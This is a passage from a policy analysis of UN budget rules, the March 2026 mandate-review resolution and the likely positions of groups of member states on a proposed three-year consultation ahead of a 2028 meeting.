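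An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If states approved $100 but paid only $80, and the UN spent the $80, it still had to credit members with the unspent $20, which it had never received. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly suspended this rule for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change would keep the UN running until its finances could be repaired, but did not make them sound enough to last.

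The UN's finances may improve by 2028. If they don't, officials could postpone the consultation's hearings even after states have approved the money, because salaries and other legal obligations would come first. Voluntary contributions paid in advance would be safer, which is another reason to prefer the Brundtland model.

### Review and expiry under the March 2026 resolution

In the resolution on mandates, states also agreed to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, and encouraged reviews every three to five years. They committed to adding retirement clauses "as appropriate", and to ordering only the meetings and reports that a resolution's objectives require.

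Mandates still do not expire by default. A mandate stays valid until officials have fully carried it out, it reaches an end date set by states, or states change or retire it. The three-year consultation would fit these rules well, since it would have an end date and need only one review. A permanent forum would fit them less well, because it might have to be justified by its measurable impact twice a decade.

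States have also begun to review existing mandates. The Secretary-General is due to list the inactive, duplicative and completed ones by the end of December 2026, and a working group of states will consider the list by the end of March 2027, according to ISHR's *UN80 member states agree on modalities for review of UN mandates*. Mandates that create institutions or set universal norms are exempt unless states decide otherwise. The Declaration could plausibly count as setting universal norms, which would protect the 2028 meeting. If states repeated the review later, a consultation that created no institution could not rely on the exemption.

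None of these rules binds a future Assembly as the Charter does. States could adopt a resolution in 2028 without a concept note or a review clause, and it would still be valid. But a sponsor who ignored procedures that 168 states had voted for would give other states an easy reason to oppose the resolution.

### How the main groups of states might respond

No government has yet taken a position on a consultation of this kind. The best evidence of their likely views is what they said when they adopted the March 2026 resolution, which UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026) summarises. Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea voted against it, and no country abstained.

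| States | What they said in March 2026 | What they might want from the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| China | Developing countries' top priority is sustainable development | A clear link to development |
| Pacific Islands Forum | Every extra report, negotiation and overlapping mandate burdens a small delegation | Few meetings, held in the region |
| Norway | New mandates need clear definitions and timelines for review | A fixed end date |
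| Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Members want "better delivery, less duplication" | Proof that UNESCO is not already doing the work |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | The process should have been driven more by member states | Control by governments |
| Pakistan | The timetable was unrealistic | A longer negotiation |
| Russia and Nicaragua | The subject was sensitive and the pace too fast | No independent commission, or no consultation at all |

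The sponsors could easily agree to a fixed end date and to hearings in the Pacific, and the hearings would improve the consultation. Some of the other wishes would change its character. If governments controlled it, participants would speak on their governments' instructions, and if it had to serve development, they could not ask whether development is the right aim.

Jamaica would be a natural sponsor because its diplomats know both the subject and the new rules. It worked on the Declaration and co-chaired the working group that wrote the March 2026 resolution. The European Union backed the Envoy and might well support a modest proposal. The United States probably would not, since it voted against the Panel's members and has withdrawn from other UN work. India is harder to predict. It paid its dues in February and has complained about "unacceptably high" unpaid contributions, according to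 The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026), so it may resist new spending while other countries still owe dues.

The Group of 77 would matter most because it has more than 130 members, and two-thirds of the whole Assembly is 129. If its members voted together, they could approve or block the money on their own. But the United States and China together account for about 42% of the regular budget, so most of the countries that could carry the vote pay little of the budget. This is one reason the budget committee prefers consensus.

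In 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the Group, complained that one member state accounted for a disproportionate share of the debt "despite having the capacity to pay". Countries losing UN services because of that debt will ask why the organisation should spend money on the distant future. The sponsors would have a better answer if developing countries had helped write the proposal, held half the seats and chosen some of the questions. One question might be what rich countries' descendants will owe poor countries' descendants, which concerns both long-term values and a dispute the Group already cares about.
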